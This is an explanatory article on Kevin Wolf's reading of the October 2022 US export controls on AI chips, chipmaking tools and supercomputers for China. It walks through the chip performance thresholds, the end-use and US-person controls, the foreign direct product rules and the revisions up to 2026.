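# Kevin Wolf's analysis of the October 2022 US export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking

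## What were the October 2022 rules, and why does Kevin Wolf's reading of them matter?

On October 7, 2022, the US government restricted China's access to advanced chips of the kind used for artificial intelligence, to supercomputers, and to the machines that make advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US controls on commercial exports, issued the restrictions. American suppliers had been able to sell many of these products to Chinese buyers without special permission, but now they needed a government licence, and BIS said it expected to refuse most applications. BIS wrote in the official text of the rules, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), that it was imposing them because China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, to design and test weapons, including nuclear and hypersonic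 ones, and to track its own citizens.

BIS phased the rules in over two weeks. The controls on chipmaking equipment took effect immediately, on October 7. Restrictions on Americans who help Chinese factories make advanced chips followed on October 12. The controls on the chips themselves and on supercomputers began on October 21, along with provisions that apply to foreign-made goods and tougher restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations already on a US blacklist. The Federal Register, the government's official journal, published the text on October 13 (87 FR 62186), so some accounts date the rules to then.

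Companies had no chance to comment before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rules. BIS used an "interim final rule", which is binding from its effective date while the agency collects comments and decides what to fix. BIS initially set a comment deadline of December 12, 2022. It made the first large revision in October 2023, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

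### Kevin Wolf

The new rules ran to more than 100 pages of amendments to regulations that few people outside the trade read. Kevin Wolf, an export control lawyer at Akin Gump in Washington, became one of the main people explaining them publicly. The New York Times quoted him on the day the rules came out, according to Akin Gump's *NY Times Quotes Kevin Wolf on China Chip Ban* (2022). Within three weeks, he had given a long interview and his firm had published a detailed guide.

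From 2010 to 2017, under President Obama, Wolf was Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Export Administration, the official responsible for policy and licensing at BIS. He also helped carry out that administration's overhaul of defence trade controls, according to his firm's biography page, Akin Gump's *Kevin J. Wolf*. He is now a partner at the firm, Akin Gump Strauss Hauer & Feld (Akin), and a non-resident senior fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. He began working on export controls in the early 1990s, as the Cold War system was ending.

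Wolf created some of the legal tools used in the 2022 rules. In an interview with the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk, *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf*, he mentioned that while in office he had created two earlier rules extending US jurisdiction to foreign-made goods, one for satellites and one for military items. He had also written the rule behind the Unverified List, which names foreign companies whose legitimacy US officials have not managed to confirm. This experience is a good reason to listen to him on what is legally new in the 2022 rules, since he can distinguish a new legal tool from an old one applied to a new target.

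He also has an interest in the outcome. ChinaTalk introduced him as a lawyer who represents many of the firms the rules affect, and according to his biography page, he regularly advises US semiconductor companies. He has appeared three times before Congress and a congressional commission to discuss the rules, and each time he said that his views were his own and that he was not advocating any change in the law on anyone else's behalf.

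That disclaimer deserves to be taken seriously, but the interest remains. Wolf's main recommendation, then and since, is that allied governments should impose the same controls as the United States. He argues for this on security grounds, but an American toolmaker would also want it while its Japanese and Dutch competitors keep selling to customers it has lost. On the other hand, Wolf thanked BIS for a "really thoughtful" rule two days after it cut off some of these clients' sales, which a lawyer who simply wanted to please them would be unlikely to do. His descriptions of what the law requires are the safest part of his work to rely on, because anyone can check them against the text. His forecasts of the controls' effects and his views on what should come next need more caution.

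### Where he set out his analysis

The *ChinaTalk* interview came first. The host, Jordan Schneider, recorded it on Sunday, October 9 (Schneider, 2022), when Wolf had had the text for about two days. Wolf explains the rules for people interested in policy, and this is the most candid of his accounts. He guessed, for instance, that BIS had skipped advance notice partly because companies would have used the warning to rush shipments to China. It is also his least precise account, because he said the rules took effect immediately, which is true of only part of the package. Later in the conversation, he correctly gave October 12 as the effective date for the restrictions on Americans.

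Akin Gump's *BIS Imposes New Controls* (2022), the guide that Wolf's firm sent to clients on October 27, is much more careful. It is meant to help clients comply, and it goes through the rules paragraph by paragraph, deliberately leaving out whether they will work, whether allies will follow and what side effects they may have. Wolf is one of fifteen lawyers it names as contacts, so it is the firm's text and not every sentence can be attributed to him. But he clearly stands behind some of it, because he reused several of its paragraphs on the purpose of the rules almost word for word when he testified to the House in May 2023.

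On December 13, 2022, Wolf went beyond explaining the rules and defended the decision to act before allies had agreed, in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (Rasser and Wolf, 2022), an article for the legal affairs site Lawfare. His co-author, Martijn Rasser, is a former CIA officer who was then running the technology programme at the Center for a New American Security, another think tank. Rasser and Wolf thought the administration had made the right call, "particularly if" it soon won allied cooperation on the substance of the rules. That condition matters because they also warned that Japanese and Dutch firms could produce substitutes for some of the restricted American machines within months.

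Three pieces of written testimony followed:

- On February 28, 2023, Wolf (2023), in *Testimony before the Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, put the rules in the history of export controls and recommended a new arrangement among allies to coordinate them.
- On May 11, 2023, Wolf (2023), in *Kevin Wolf Testimony Before the House Foreign Affairs Oversight and Accountability Subcommittee*, summarised what BIS had done about Russia and China since the start of 2022, and asked Congress to give the agency far more money and staff.
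- On May 23, 2024, Wolf (2024), in *Testimony before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, addressed the question of whether the controls were working and how foreign governments had received them.

The 2024 testimony is the most useful of the three for judging his expectations, because by then he had more than a year and a half of experience to draw on. But he warned that he was "reporting anecdotes and impressions" about the controls' effectiveness.

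In a late 2025 television interview, TaiwanPlus' *How Export Controls Became Washington's Favorite National Security Tool*, Wolf explained how officials set the technical thresholds for chips, using the chip designer Nvidia's experience under successive Biden and Trump rules as an example. He also called Washington's recent deals with Beijing, which covered rare earth minerals and the affiliates of blacklisted companies, unprecedented. But his detailed written analysis of the October 2022 rules dates from 2022 to 2024, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since changed its policy on important points. In January 2026, it began reviewing licence applications for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case, according to its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). On November 16, 2026, it added controls on some remote access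 to computing power in foreign data centres, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

### How US export control works

Wolf said on a podcast that export controls govern "three verbs" as applied to four types of things, according to *Kevin Wolf Talks Export Controls on ITIF Podcast*, a summary by his firm, Akin Gump. The verbs are export, reexport and transfer. A company exports a chip when it ships it from California to Singapore. Someone reexports the chip by sending it on from Singapore to Shenzhen, and the buyer in Shenzhen transfers it within the country by passing it to a firm in Beijing. Any of these steps may need a licence, even if the person taking it is not American.

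Export controls cover physical goods (which the regulations call "commodities"), software, technology and, in some cases, services. "Technology" means know-how, such as the blueprints for a chip or the instructions for running a production line. Lawyers call goods, software and technology "items". A service is work that someone does, which is harder to stop at a border, and US law treats it separately.

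BIS does all this through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), under powers that Congress gave it in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An item is "subject to the EAR" if it falls within the regulations' scope. All US-origin items do, wherever they are in the world. Most foreign-made items outside the United States do not, unless they contain enough controlled American content or were made with certain American technology, software or equipment. An item can be subject to the EAR without needing an export licence, as with an American toaster sent to Shanghai.

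Whether an exporter needs a licence depends first on the Commerce Control List. Each entry has a code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The new entry for advanced AI chips, for example, is 3A090. The 3 stands for electronics and the A for finished hardware; B would mean production equipment, C materials, D software and E technology. Each entry also lists one or more reasons for control, which determine the destinations that require a licence. BIS controlled 3A090 chips for "regional stability", which in this case it applied only to China, and for anti-terrorism, which covers countries such as Iran and North Korea. In 2022, a company could therefore ship such a chip to an ordinary customer in France without a licence but needed one to ship it to China. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are classed as EAR99, and most of them can go to most countries without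 a licence.

A licence is permission for a transaction that the rules would otherwise forbid. BIS decides on applications together with other departments, and Wolf told the House subcommittee that by 2023 the system was handling well over 40,000 applications and other requests a year. For most transactions covered by the October rules, BIS set a "presumption of denial", meaning that it expects to refuse a licence. For factories in China whose owners are headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries, it said it would review applications case by case. The regulations also contain licence exceptions, which let qualifying exporters send things like replacement parts without applying.

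Wolf told ChinaTalk that export controls have "three legs of a stool": lists of items, controls on particular end users, and controls on particular end uses.

A list-based control applies to an item because of its technical characteristics. For example, exporting a sufficiently fast AI chip to China requires a licence even if the buyer is a university that wants it for weather modelling.

An end-user control restricts exports based on who receives the item or takes part in the deal. The best-known example is the Entity List, the BIS blacklist of foreign organisations. An American firm can sell an ordinary office printer to almost any business in Guangzhou without a licence, but it needs one to sell the same printer to the National Supercomputing Center there, because that centre is on the list.

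An end-use control restricts a product based on what it will be used for. Suppose an American company makes plain air filters that appear on no control list. It can ship them to a hospital in Shanghai, but it has to apply for a licence if it knows that the customer will use them to produce chips at a plant that makes advanced ones. Because the control depends heavily on what the seller knows, BIS tells exporters to ask customers how they intend to use a product and to look at other available information.

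Wolf says all three are needed because some goods are too widely available for a government to sensibly restrict them for a whole country. It has to restrict sales to worrying buyers or for worrying purposes instead.

Wolf described a fourth kind of control separately in the same interview and defined it in the glossary of his 2024 testimony. A US person control restricts the individual or company doing the work, even when US law does not cover the product. "US person" covers American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, refugees and asylees protected by the United States, US companies and their foreign branches, and anyone who is in the United States. Under the rules as BIS first issued them in October 2022, an American engineer working for a Japanese toolmaker therefore needed a US licence to service a Japanese machine at an advanced chip plant in China, while a Japanese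 colleague doing the same job did not. The United States had previously used this control mainly against support for missiles and for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. In October 2022 BIS applied it to the manufacture of commercial chips, alongside the other three kinds of control.

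## Which chips, machines and uses did the rules control?

In October 2022, BIS put fast AI chips, the computers that contain them and some chipmaking tools on the Commerce Control List. It also restricted exports of many other products, including unlisted ones, when the exporter knew they were going to an advanced chip factory, a maker of chipmaking equipment or a supercomputer in China.

### The test for AI chips

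A chip fell under the new entry, 3A090, only if it met two conditions. One was that its inputs and outputs could transfer at least 600 gigabytes per second in total to and from other chips, not counting volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. Developers train large AI models on many chips that constantly exchange results, so slow connections between them delay training.

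The other condition was processing speed. A chip met it if its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved, came to 4,800 or more. Chips can do more operations per second on shorter numbers, so multiplying by the length puts the speeds on one scale. In its technical notes, the Bureau of Industry and Security gave the example of 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second and 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which both come to 4,800.

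Nvidia's A100 chip performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Since 312 × 16 = 4,992, it was fast enough to meet the second condition. Its links carry 600 gigabytes per second, so it met both conditions, and an exporter needed a licence to send it to China. After the rules came out, Nvidia made the A800 for Chinese customers. It could do as much arithmetic as the A100, but its links carried only 400 gigabytes per second, so 3A090 did not cover it.

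BIS had tried to prevent cruder ways around the test. Exporters had to use the highest speeds that the manufacturer claimed in any manual or brochure. The entry also covered chips that were "programmable to have" the higher transfer rate, so a designer could not avoid the controls by slowing the links with a setting that the customer could change back. BIS was more lenient with chips that can skip the zeros in a matrix and so run faster on certain problems. It counted only their speed without that shortcut.

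Chinese designers of AI chips had to pass the same test if they wanted a foreign factory to make their chips with American technology. In November 2022 the Financial Times reported that some of them were slowing down their processors to stay under the limits. Akin Gump's *Financial Times Quotes Kevin Wolf on Chinese Chip Designers and Export Controls* (2022) reports that Wolf thought the US government was unlikely to license companies to work with China on advanced chip design, because BIS had said it would "presumptively" deny such applications. In the quoted remarks, he doesn't say whether the slower designs were a problem for the policy. But because a chip just over the limits had almost no chance of a licence, designers had a reason to stay just under them, where 3A090 didn't require one.

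### Computers and less powerful chips

BIS created a second entry, 4A090, for computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain at least one chip over the 3A090 limit. Without it, exporters could easily have avoided the chip control by shipping the chips inside servers.

Akin Gump compared this to the "see-through" rule in the State Department's arms export regulations, under which a controlled part can make the whole product controlled. The firm called this "a rare break" from normal practice under the EAR, where exporters classify a product by its own characteristics, regardless of how its parts are classified.

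When a commenter made the same complaint, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rejected the description. It argued that the computer still has its own classification and that adding a powerful chip changes what the computer can do. Exporters already had to look at a computer's processor to work out its performance, so BIS did not think the approach was new. Elsewhere, it pointed out that 4A090 covers only general-purpose computers. For example, BIS does not treat a DNA sequencer as a computer, whatever chip it contains.

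The DNA sequencer is the best argument for BIS's position, since a full see-through rule would cover it too. But Akin Gump was right that, in practice, one chip decides whether a company selling servers needs a licence for the whole machine.

Some powerful products belong under other entries on the list, often because they have encryption features. In 2022 BIS required a licence for anything "elsewhere" on the list that met the new performance limits, and left exporters to work out which products those were. Companies complained that their compliance systems could not handle this. In October 2023 BIS gave way and named nine entries where such products might be. It gave each a separate paragraph, ending in ".z", for the products that needed a licence.

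Below 3A090, a much lower tier, 3A991.p, covers chips that perform at least 8 trillion operations per second or exchange at least 150 gigabytes per second. The slowed-down chip in the example above, with links of 400 gigabytes per second, falls in this tier. A matching entry covers computers that contain such chips. Exporters could still send these chips and computers to most Chinese customers without a licence, but not to the Chinese military. The change was larger for Russia and Belarus. As Akin Gump explained, the chips had been EAR99 items that could go there freely, and they now needed a licence.

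### Chipmaking tools

The new entry for machines, 3B090, was narrow. Wolf told ChinaTalk that it listed 11 types of tool, which he thought were generally deposition equipment, used to lay thin films of material on a silicon wafer. BIS chose tools that matter for making advanced logic chips, the kind that do calculations.

The entry describes the tools in detail. It covers one type only if it can fill holes with tungsten or cobalt, leaving no gaps, at temperatures below 500°C. The holes must be less than 40 nanometres wide and more than five times as deep as they are wide. The entry also covers specially designed parts for the listed tools, and BIS extended its controls to the software and know-how needed to develop or produce them.

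### Who could get a licence?

BIS controlled the chips, the computers and the tools on the ground of "regional stability". The EAR already included that ground, but BIS added a new version that applied only to China. Akin Gump's alert correctly described it as "China-specific". Wolf called it "a whole new reason for control" in the ChinaTalk interview, which is not quite right.

BIS made an unusual exemption from the new China requirement for "deemed exports". A deemed export occurs when an American company shows controlled technology to a foreign employee in the United States, which US law normally treats as an export to the employee's home country. Under the exemption, a Chinese engineer in California could go on working on advanced chip designs without a new licence, although sending the same designs to Shanghai would need one.

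The rules still covered some deemed exports. BIS had also applied an older national security control to the know-how for 4A090 computers, and a commenter pointed out that this control covered deemed exports to nationals of every country except Canada. BIS agreed that this was a mistake and corrected it a year later.

The rules made an exception to the presumption of denial for companies in China with headquarters in the US or an allied country, whose licence applications would be reviewed case by case. Akin Gump described the exception as covering transactions that involve such companies, but the rule's text limits it to chipmaking items and supplies for advanced chip factories and does not extend it to AI chips. A South Korean memory maker could get case-by-case review of a licence application to keep its Chinese factory running, but an American firm that wanted A100s for its Beijing office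 faced the same presumption of denial as a Chinese firm. Akin Gump noted press reports that some foreign-owned factories had already received one-year licences by late October 2022.

Existing exceptions to the licence requirement allowed companies to send replacement parts and software fixes for AI chips and computers they had exported legally, and allowed the US government to ship items for its own use. Only the government exception applied to the tools in 3B090.

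BIS also issued a temporary general licence, which ran from October 21, 2022 to April 7, 2023. Many companies sent chips to China for assembly, testing or distribution before selling them elsewhere, and the new rules would have stopped this immediately. The licence let companies that were not from China or another country of concern continue, as long as the final customer was not in China. Wolf said this gave them time to find another way to do the work.

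BIS expected the rules to produce about 1,700 extra licence applications a year. It attributed 1,600 of them to the chip and computer controls, 50 to the new tool entry and 30 to the end-use controls. This was a small addition to the tens of thousands of applications the system handled. But it is a poor measure of how much trade the rules affected, because an exporter that expects a refusal has little reason to apply.

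### Controls on what the buyer does

The end-use controls are in section 744.23 of the EAR, and they cover much more than the new list entries. No licence exceptions apply to them.

They restrict exports to advanced chip factories in China. A factory counts as advanced if it makes any of the following:

- logic chips at 16/14 nanometres or below, or with "non-planar" transistors, which stick up from the surface of the chip instead of lying flat
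- NAND chips, used for storage, with 128 layers or more
- DRAM chips, used for working memory, at 18 nanometres "half-pitch" or below (half the distance between neighbouring repeated features)

An exporter needs a licence for any item subject to the EAR, however simple, if the exporter knows it will be used to develop or produce chips at such a factory.

Wolf told ChinaTalk that an exporter that does not know what a factory makes must "either get a license or find out" that the chips are not advanced. That is good advice for his clients, but the legal requirement is narrower. It applies only to products in the list's categories for chipmaking equipment, materials, software and technology. High-grade clean-room filters, for example, are on the list, so a supplier that cannot find out what a Chinese chip factory makes needs a licence to send them. A supplier of plain air filters, which are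 not on the list, needs a licence only if it knows that the factory is advanced and will use them in production.

But BIS did not want exporters to rely on ignorance, and its advice to question customers also covered sales through distributors. If a distributor had not yet found a buyer, the exporter could ask it for a written promise to identify the buyer later or to apply for any licence needed. Akin Gump took this to mean that companies should actively try to find out where their products would end up.

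The control on makers of chipmaking equipment is the broadest. An exporter needs a licence for any item subject to the EAR that it knows will be used to develop or produce most kinds of chipmaking equipment in China, or parts for it. This applies even to old technology. The listed equipment includes lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on wafers, if they can print features smaller than 2,500 nanometres. That threshold is more than 150 times the 16-nanometre limit for logic chips. An American company could therefore need a licence to sell an ordinary bearing to a Chinese firm building machines for very old kinds of chips.

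Wolf told ChinaTalk that BIS was deliberately trying not to affect older chips. That fairly describes the treatment of chip factories, since one that makes only older chips can still buy most American supplies, but not the treatment of equipment makers. Wolf said in the same interview that the control covered equipment "of almost any sort", and Akin Gump's alert says that it applies regardless of the generation of chips the equipment is for. The likely reason is that a company that learns to build simple tools can go on to build better ones, but BIS did not explicitly say so in 2022.

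The last of these controls is on supercomputers. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision, or 200 petaflops at 32-bit, in a space of 41,600 cubic feet or less. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second, and the space is about the size of a room 65 feet long, 64 feet wide and 10 feet high. The definition doesn't depend on who owns the machine or what it is for, so it could cover a company's AI data centre as well as a weapons laboratory's supercomputer.

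Exporters need a licence for most listed chips and computers if they know the items will go into a supercomputer in China or be used to operate or repair one. This covers lower-tier chips such as the slowed-down chip with 400-gigabyte links. In 2022, an exporter could sell that chip without a licence to an ordinary Chinese customer, but not to one it knew was building a supercomputer.

### How the chip rules changed

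The A800 showed the weakness of the original test. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it had learned of chips outside the controls that were nearly as good for training AI models as the restricted ones. It removed the condition about links between chips. In one reply to commenters the Bureau said that it had kept this condition, but the new version of 3A090 does not contain it. From November 17, 2023, any data centre chip that scored 4,800 or more for "total processing performance", a clarified version of the old speed calculation, was in the top tier of the control. The chip in the example scores 4,992, so slowing its links no longer kept it out of that tier.

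BIS also added a test of "performance density" to stop customers from buying a larger number of smaller chips instead. Performance density is the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a score as low as 1,600 is still in the top tier if its density is at least 5.92. If a designer splits an 800-square-millimetre chip that scores 4,992 into three equal parts, each part scores 1,664, well below 4,800. But each also has a third of the area, so its density is still 6.24 and BIS controls all three.

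A second tier covered somewhat weaker data centre chips. Exporters could send these to China without a full licence application if they notified BIS first and it raised no objection within 25 days. They could use the same procedure for powerful chips meant for gaming and other consumer uses, and 3A090 did not cover consumer chips that scored below 4,800. BIS also extended the licence requirement to many countries besides China because it worried that Chinese buyers were getting chips through them.

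The rules then changed repeatedly. In December 2024, BIS added controls on the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). In January 2025, it issued a rule that would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips, with countries in three tiers, but the Trump administration withdrew the rule in May. The administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, another chip the company had adapted to the controls. In August, the administration approved H20 sales in return for 15% of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service said this payment might conflict with the constitutional ban on export taxes and with a law that bars BIS from charging for licences.

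The largest loosening came next. On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its much more powerful H200 to China if the government received 25%, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security put this into effect on January 15, 2026, with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips, if they were already on sale in the United States.

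To qualify for this treatment, a chip must have a processing score below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* (2026). The processing limit is more than four times the figure BIS used in 2022. The exporter must also meet many other conditions, including showing that the sales will not delay American orders and that the total processing power it sends to China is no more than half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. It must explain how the buyer will prevent unauthorised remote use, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment on US territory.

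The testing requirement also has a financial purpose. The administration imposed a 25% tariff on imports of these chips, with exemptions for many American users but none for chips bound for China. A foreign-made H200 has to enter the United States for testing before it can go to China, and the government collects the tariff on entry.

Under the January 2026 rule, an exporter still needs a licence to send a 3A090 chip to China. BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips above the new limits and for chips that reach China from a third country or change hands inside China. But BIS will now consider applications to export the 312-trillion-operation chip that it set out to keep from China in 2022, which is well within the new limits, if the chip is still on sale in the United States and the exporter ships it from there.

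## How did the rules reach Americans abroad and foreign-made goods?

Controls on chips, tools and factories apply only to items subject to the EAR, and much of what a Chinese chip factory needs falls outside those regulations. In October 2022 BIS addressed this gap by restricting what Americans could do with foreign items and by widening the range of foreign items subject to the EAR.

### Americans and foreign machines

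Section 744.6 of the EAR contains the restriction on Americans. From October 12, 2022, a US person needed a licence to ship an item not subject to the EAR to an advanced chip factory in China, to "facilitate" the shipment, or to service the item there. The same licence requirement applied to foreign machines that matched the technical description in 3B090, whatever the factory made. A US person who did not know what a factory made needed a licence only for items in the list's chipmaking categories, as with the end-use controls.

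Wolf told the Senate Banking Committee in February 2023 that the older control on support for missiles and weapons of mass destruction dates from the early 1990s. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 required the President to control Americans' work on those weapons, on foreign maritime nuclear projects and for foreign military intelligence services. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) implemented this requirement in January 2021 through *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021).

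Commercial chips are not on that list, so BIS covered them through a procedure known as "is informed". Under section 744.6, BIS can tell US persons that an activity *could* support one of the listed weapons programmes, and they then need a licence even if they know of no such link. It can do this by letter to a single company or by amending the regulations, which informs everyone at once. Akin Gump noted press reports that several US companies had received letters in the summer of 2022 about exports to China for advanced chips or computing. The firm said the October rules "essentially codify and expand upon" those letters.

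The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued that China deliberately mixes its civilian and military industries, so an American who repairs a machine cannot tell whether its chips will end up in a missile. The chip restriction is therefore still legally a weapons control. This argument has no obvious limit, since the Chinese military presumably draws on many other civilian industries too. Wolf told ChinaTalk that the approach was "really quite creative and novel". That fairly describes how BIS used the power, but the power itself was already in the regulations.

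BIS expected only five extra licence applications a year from the restriction on work for advanced factories. Its licensing system was plainly built for goods, since BIS told applicants to file a person's work as a "reexport" and to type "U.S. person activity" into another field.

### An engineer on an older production line

Suppose an American citizen works for a South Korean toolmaker. A Chinese chip company asks her employer to repair a machine that is not subject to the EAR. The machine is on a line that makes 28-nanometre chips, which are too old to count as advanced, but another line in the same building makes 14-nanometre chips.

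In late 2022, an American working on chip production in China needed a US licence if the "facility" made advanced chips, even if her own production line did not. The restriction covered all chip production at the facility, which the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) define as "a building or outdoor area" used for a particular purpose.

Akin Gump pointed out this consequence in its alert of October 27, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed it the next day in its *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022). If a building contains both kinds of line, the control covers the whole building. If the 28-nanometre line had been in a separate building on the same campus, the engineer could have repaired the machine without a licence, although BIS expected companies to check carefully which building their work was for.

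The building test is crude, but an outsider can apply it more easily than a test based on individual machines, which a factory could move to another line once the engineer had left.

The Bureau of Industry and Security rewrote the section in October 2023, in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), and amended it three more times by January 2025. The version in force in August 2026, published in the government's online regulations (eCFR) as *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, exempts individuals who work for companies based in the United States or in certain allied countries, including South Korea, unless an owner from China or another arms-embargoed country holds a majority stake. Under that version, the engineer would not need a licence.

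She would still need a licence if she worked for a Chinese toolmaker. If she freelanced for both a Chinese toolmaker and the South Korean one, she would need a licence only for the Chinese company's work. The exemption also does not cover American companies, which are still US persons.

This change was sensible because, under the original rule, a South Korean toolmaker could most easily avoid the problem by keeping Americans off its Chinese contracts. Some Americans would have lost their jobs, and the repairs would have continued. The current version also leaves out advanced factories in China whose ultimate owners are based in allied countries.

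### What counts as facilitating?

Akin Gump's lawyers had trouble interpreting "facilitate" and "servicing", which BIS had not defined. For "servicing", they followed BIS's usual practice of relying on dictionaries and industry standards. For "facilitate", they suggested that companies look at how the Treasury Department uses the word in its sanctions rules.

Treasury interprets facilitation broadly. For example, a California company might receive a repair request from an advanced chip factory in China and forward it to its Singapore subsidiary, which has no American staff. Treasury would treat the referral as facilitation if its sanctions barred the California company from doing the work itself. It would also object if the company changed its internal policies so that the subsidiary could take the job. But Akin Gump warned that BIS was not bound by Treasury's interpretation and had not referred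 to it.

Wolf had sounded more certain in the ChinaTalk interview. Asked whether an American firm could set up a group of non-Americans to do this business, he replied that the firm would break the rules by making the arrangement, even if the people and technology were wholly foreign. He added that this also covered supercomputers, but section 744.6 applied only to chip production and chipmaking tools.

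BIS's answers of October 28 were narrower than Treasury's approach. BIS said the restriction applied to people who authorise a shipment, deliver the goods or service them. Servicing includes maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishment. The restriction did not apply to clerical work, such as arranging transport or preparing financial documents, unless the person knew of a violation. So an American vice-president who approved a shipment to an advanced factory needed a licence, but the assistant who booked the freight did not. BIS did not mention referrals, so the Californian company still had no clear answer.

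Engineers got little relief. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *BIS Publishes FAQs for Export Controls* (2022), "virtually any type of direct support for servicing" by a US person would still be prohibited. Thea Kendler, who by then held Wolf's old post at BIS, stressed in a speech on November 2 that the guidance covered only the new chip restrictions (Kendler (2022), in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*), so an assistant who books freight for a foreign missile programme, for example, can't rely on it.

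The guidance came 16 days after the restriction took effect. *Just the Facts*, from another law firm, ArentFox Schiff, remarked that the clerical exclusion "would have been a nice thing to know" at the start. BIS later moved its list of covered activities and the clerical exclusion into the regulation, and added that installing a machine counts as servicing. The regulation still uses the word "facilitating" but does not define it.

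### When is a foreign-made item subject to US law?

A foreign direct product rule makes a foreign-made item subject to the EAR because of how a company made it. The company may have used certain American technology or software directly, for instance to design a chip, or made the item in a factory where a major piece of equipment is itself the product of American technology.

A foreign-made item can fall under US law even if it contains no American parts. The equipment used to make it can be foreign too, as Ryuta Hamamoto of TIMEWELL, a Japanese firm that sells compliance software, explains (Hamamoto (2026), in *Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) Explained*). A machine built in Japan can bring its output under US law if the manufacturer relied on American technology to build it. The older "de minimis" rule, by contrast, applies for most destinations when controlled American content exceeds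 25% of a product's value.

Each rule also has a target, such as a country, a group of organisations or a use. In the newer rules, an item is subject to the EAR only if there is "knowledge" that it is going to that target.

Wolf traces the idea behind the foreign direct product rule to 1959. In its traditional form, the rule covered sensitive foreign-made products that were made with sensitive American technology. If a French company used controlled American technology to make a type of laser that was also controlled, the United States treated the laser as if an American factory had made it. Wolf's own versions, from his time in office, did the same for military and satellite items when BIS took over responsibility for some of them.

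The Trump administration broke with this approach in its rule on the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, introduced in May 2020 and greatly expanded that August. The rule targeted a customer rather than a type of product. It applied to almost any product, even an ordinary one that no government controlled, if a company had made it with certain American technology or equipment and Huawei was involved in the deal.

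The Biden administration used the same technique against Russia and Belarus after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, but exempted goods from countries that had adopted similar controls. The three rules for China that followed in October had no such exemption.

One of the three targeted 28 Chinese organisations that BIS had put on the Entity List between 2015 and 2021. They include seven national supercomputing centres, the National University of Defense Technology, and companies such as SenseTime and iFlytek. BIS said the university had used American processors to build supercomputers that the US government believed were used in nuclear weapons work. The listings had cut these organisations off from American goods but not from most foreign ones, and BIS noted that many supercomputer parts based on American technology are made abroad.

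Under the new rule, a Malaysian factory that makes hard drives on American equipment needs a US licence to sell one to the Guangzhou supercomputing centre, or to anyone else if it knows the drive will go into a computer the centre has ordered. Akin Gump described this as "28 Huawei-like (but not identical)" rules. They were slightly broader than the Huawei rule, because they also counted American encryption technology, and BIS was less willing to grant licences. In the ChinaTalk interview, Wolf conflated this rule with a separate change to the Unverified List that BIS made on the same day.

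Another of the October rules covered foreign-made chips and computers that reached the performance limits in 3A090 and 4A090, if they were going to China or into most kinds of products going there. The last covered foreign-made items for supercomputers in China, even if the items themselves were not powerful.

### A Chinese chip made in Taiwan

An example helps explain the advanced computing rule. A company in Shenzhen designs an AI chip fast enough to fall under 3A090. It has no factory, so it sends the design to a contract manufacturer, or foundry, in Taiwan and wants the finished chips shipped to China.

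The foundry uses equipment based on American technology, so the chips it makes can be subject to the EAR. These chips exceed the performance limits and are going to China, so the foundry needs a US licence to ship them.

But the company already needed an American licence to send the design to Taiwan, even by email. Its engineers had used chip design software that was subject to the EAR, which made the design a direct product of American software. BIS required a licence to export such a design from China to anywhere in the world if a company headquartered there had developed it. Akin Gump called this requirement "novel" and did not expect BIS to grant many such licences, since its policy was to presume denial.

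BIS can hardly stop a Chinese company from emailing a chip design to a foundry abroad, but it has more influence over the foundry. Under the EAR, nobody may do anything further with technology that was exported without a required licence, so a foundry that makes a chip from such a design itself breaks US law. BIS therefore advised companies outside China to confirm that a Chinese customer had a licence for its design.

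The licence requirement for the design does not depend on where the chips will go. If the Shenzhen company planned to sell all of them in Germany, the foundry would not need a licence under this rule to send them there, but the company would still need one to send the design to Taiwan. BIS justified this by saying that chips designed by Chinese companies had previously been diverted to the Chinese military.

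The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) set out extra checks for foundries and for companies that package and test chips.

### How many rules are there?

Akin Gump counted seven foreign direct product rules in October 2022. Four months later, Wolf told the Senate there were "essentially ten". BIS had added only one in the meantime, for Iran, which doesn't account for the difference. All the rules are now in section 734.9 of the EAR. The dates below come mainly from Hamamoto.

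| Paragraph | What or whom it targets | Introduced |
|---|---|---|
| (b) | Sensitive items with civilian and military uses | 1959, in its original form |
| (c) | Satellite and spacecraft items | Obama administration |
| (d) | Military items | Obama administration |
| (e)(1) | Huawei and related companies | May 2020 |
| (e)(2) | The 28 Chinese organisations | October 2022 |
| (e)(3) | Organisations linked to advanced chip production | December 2024 |
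| (f) | Russia and Belarus | February 2022 |
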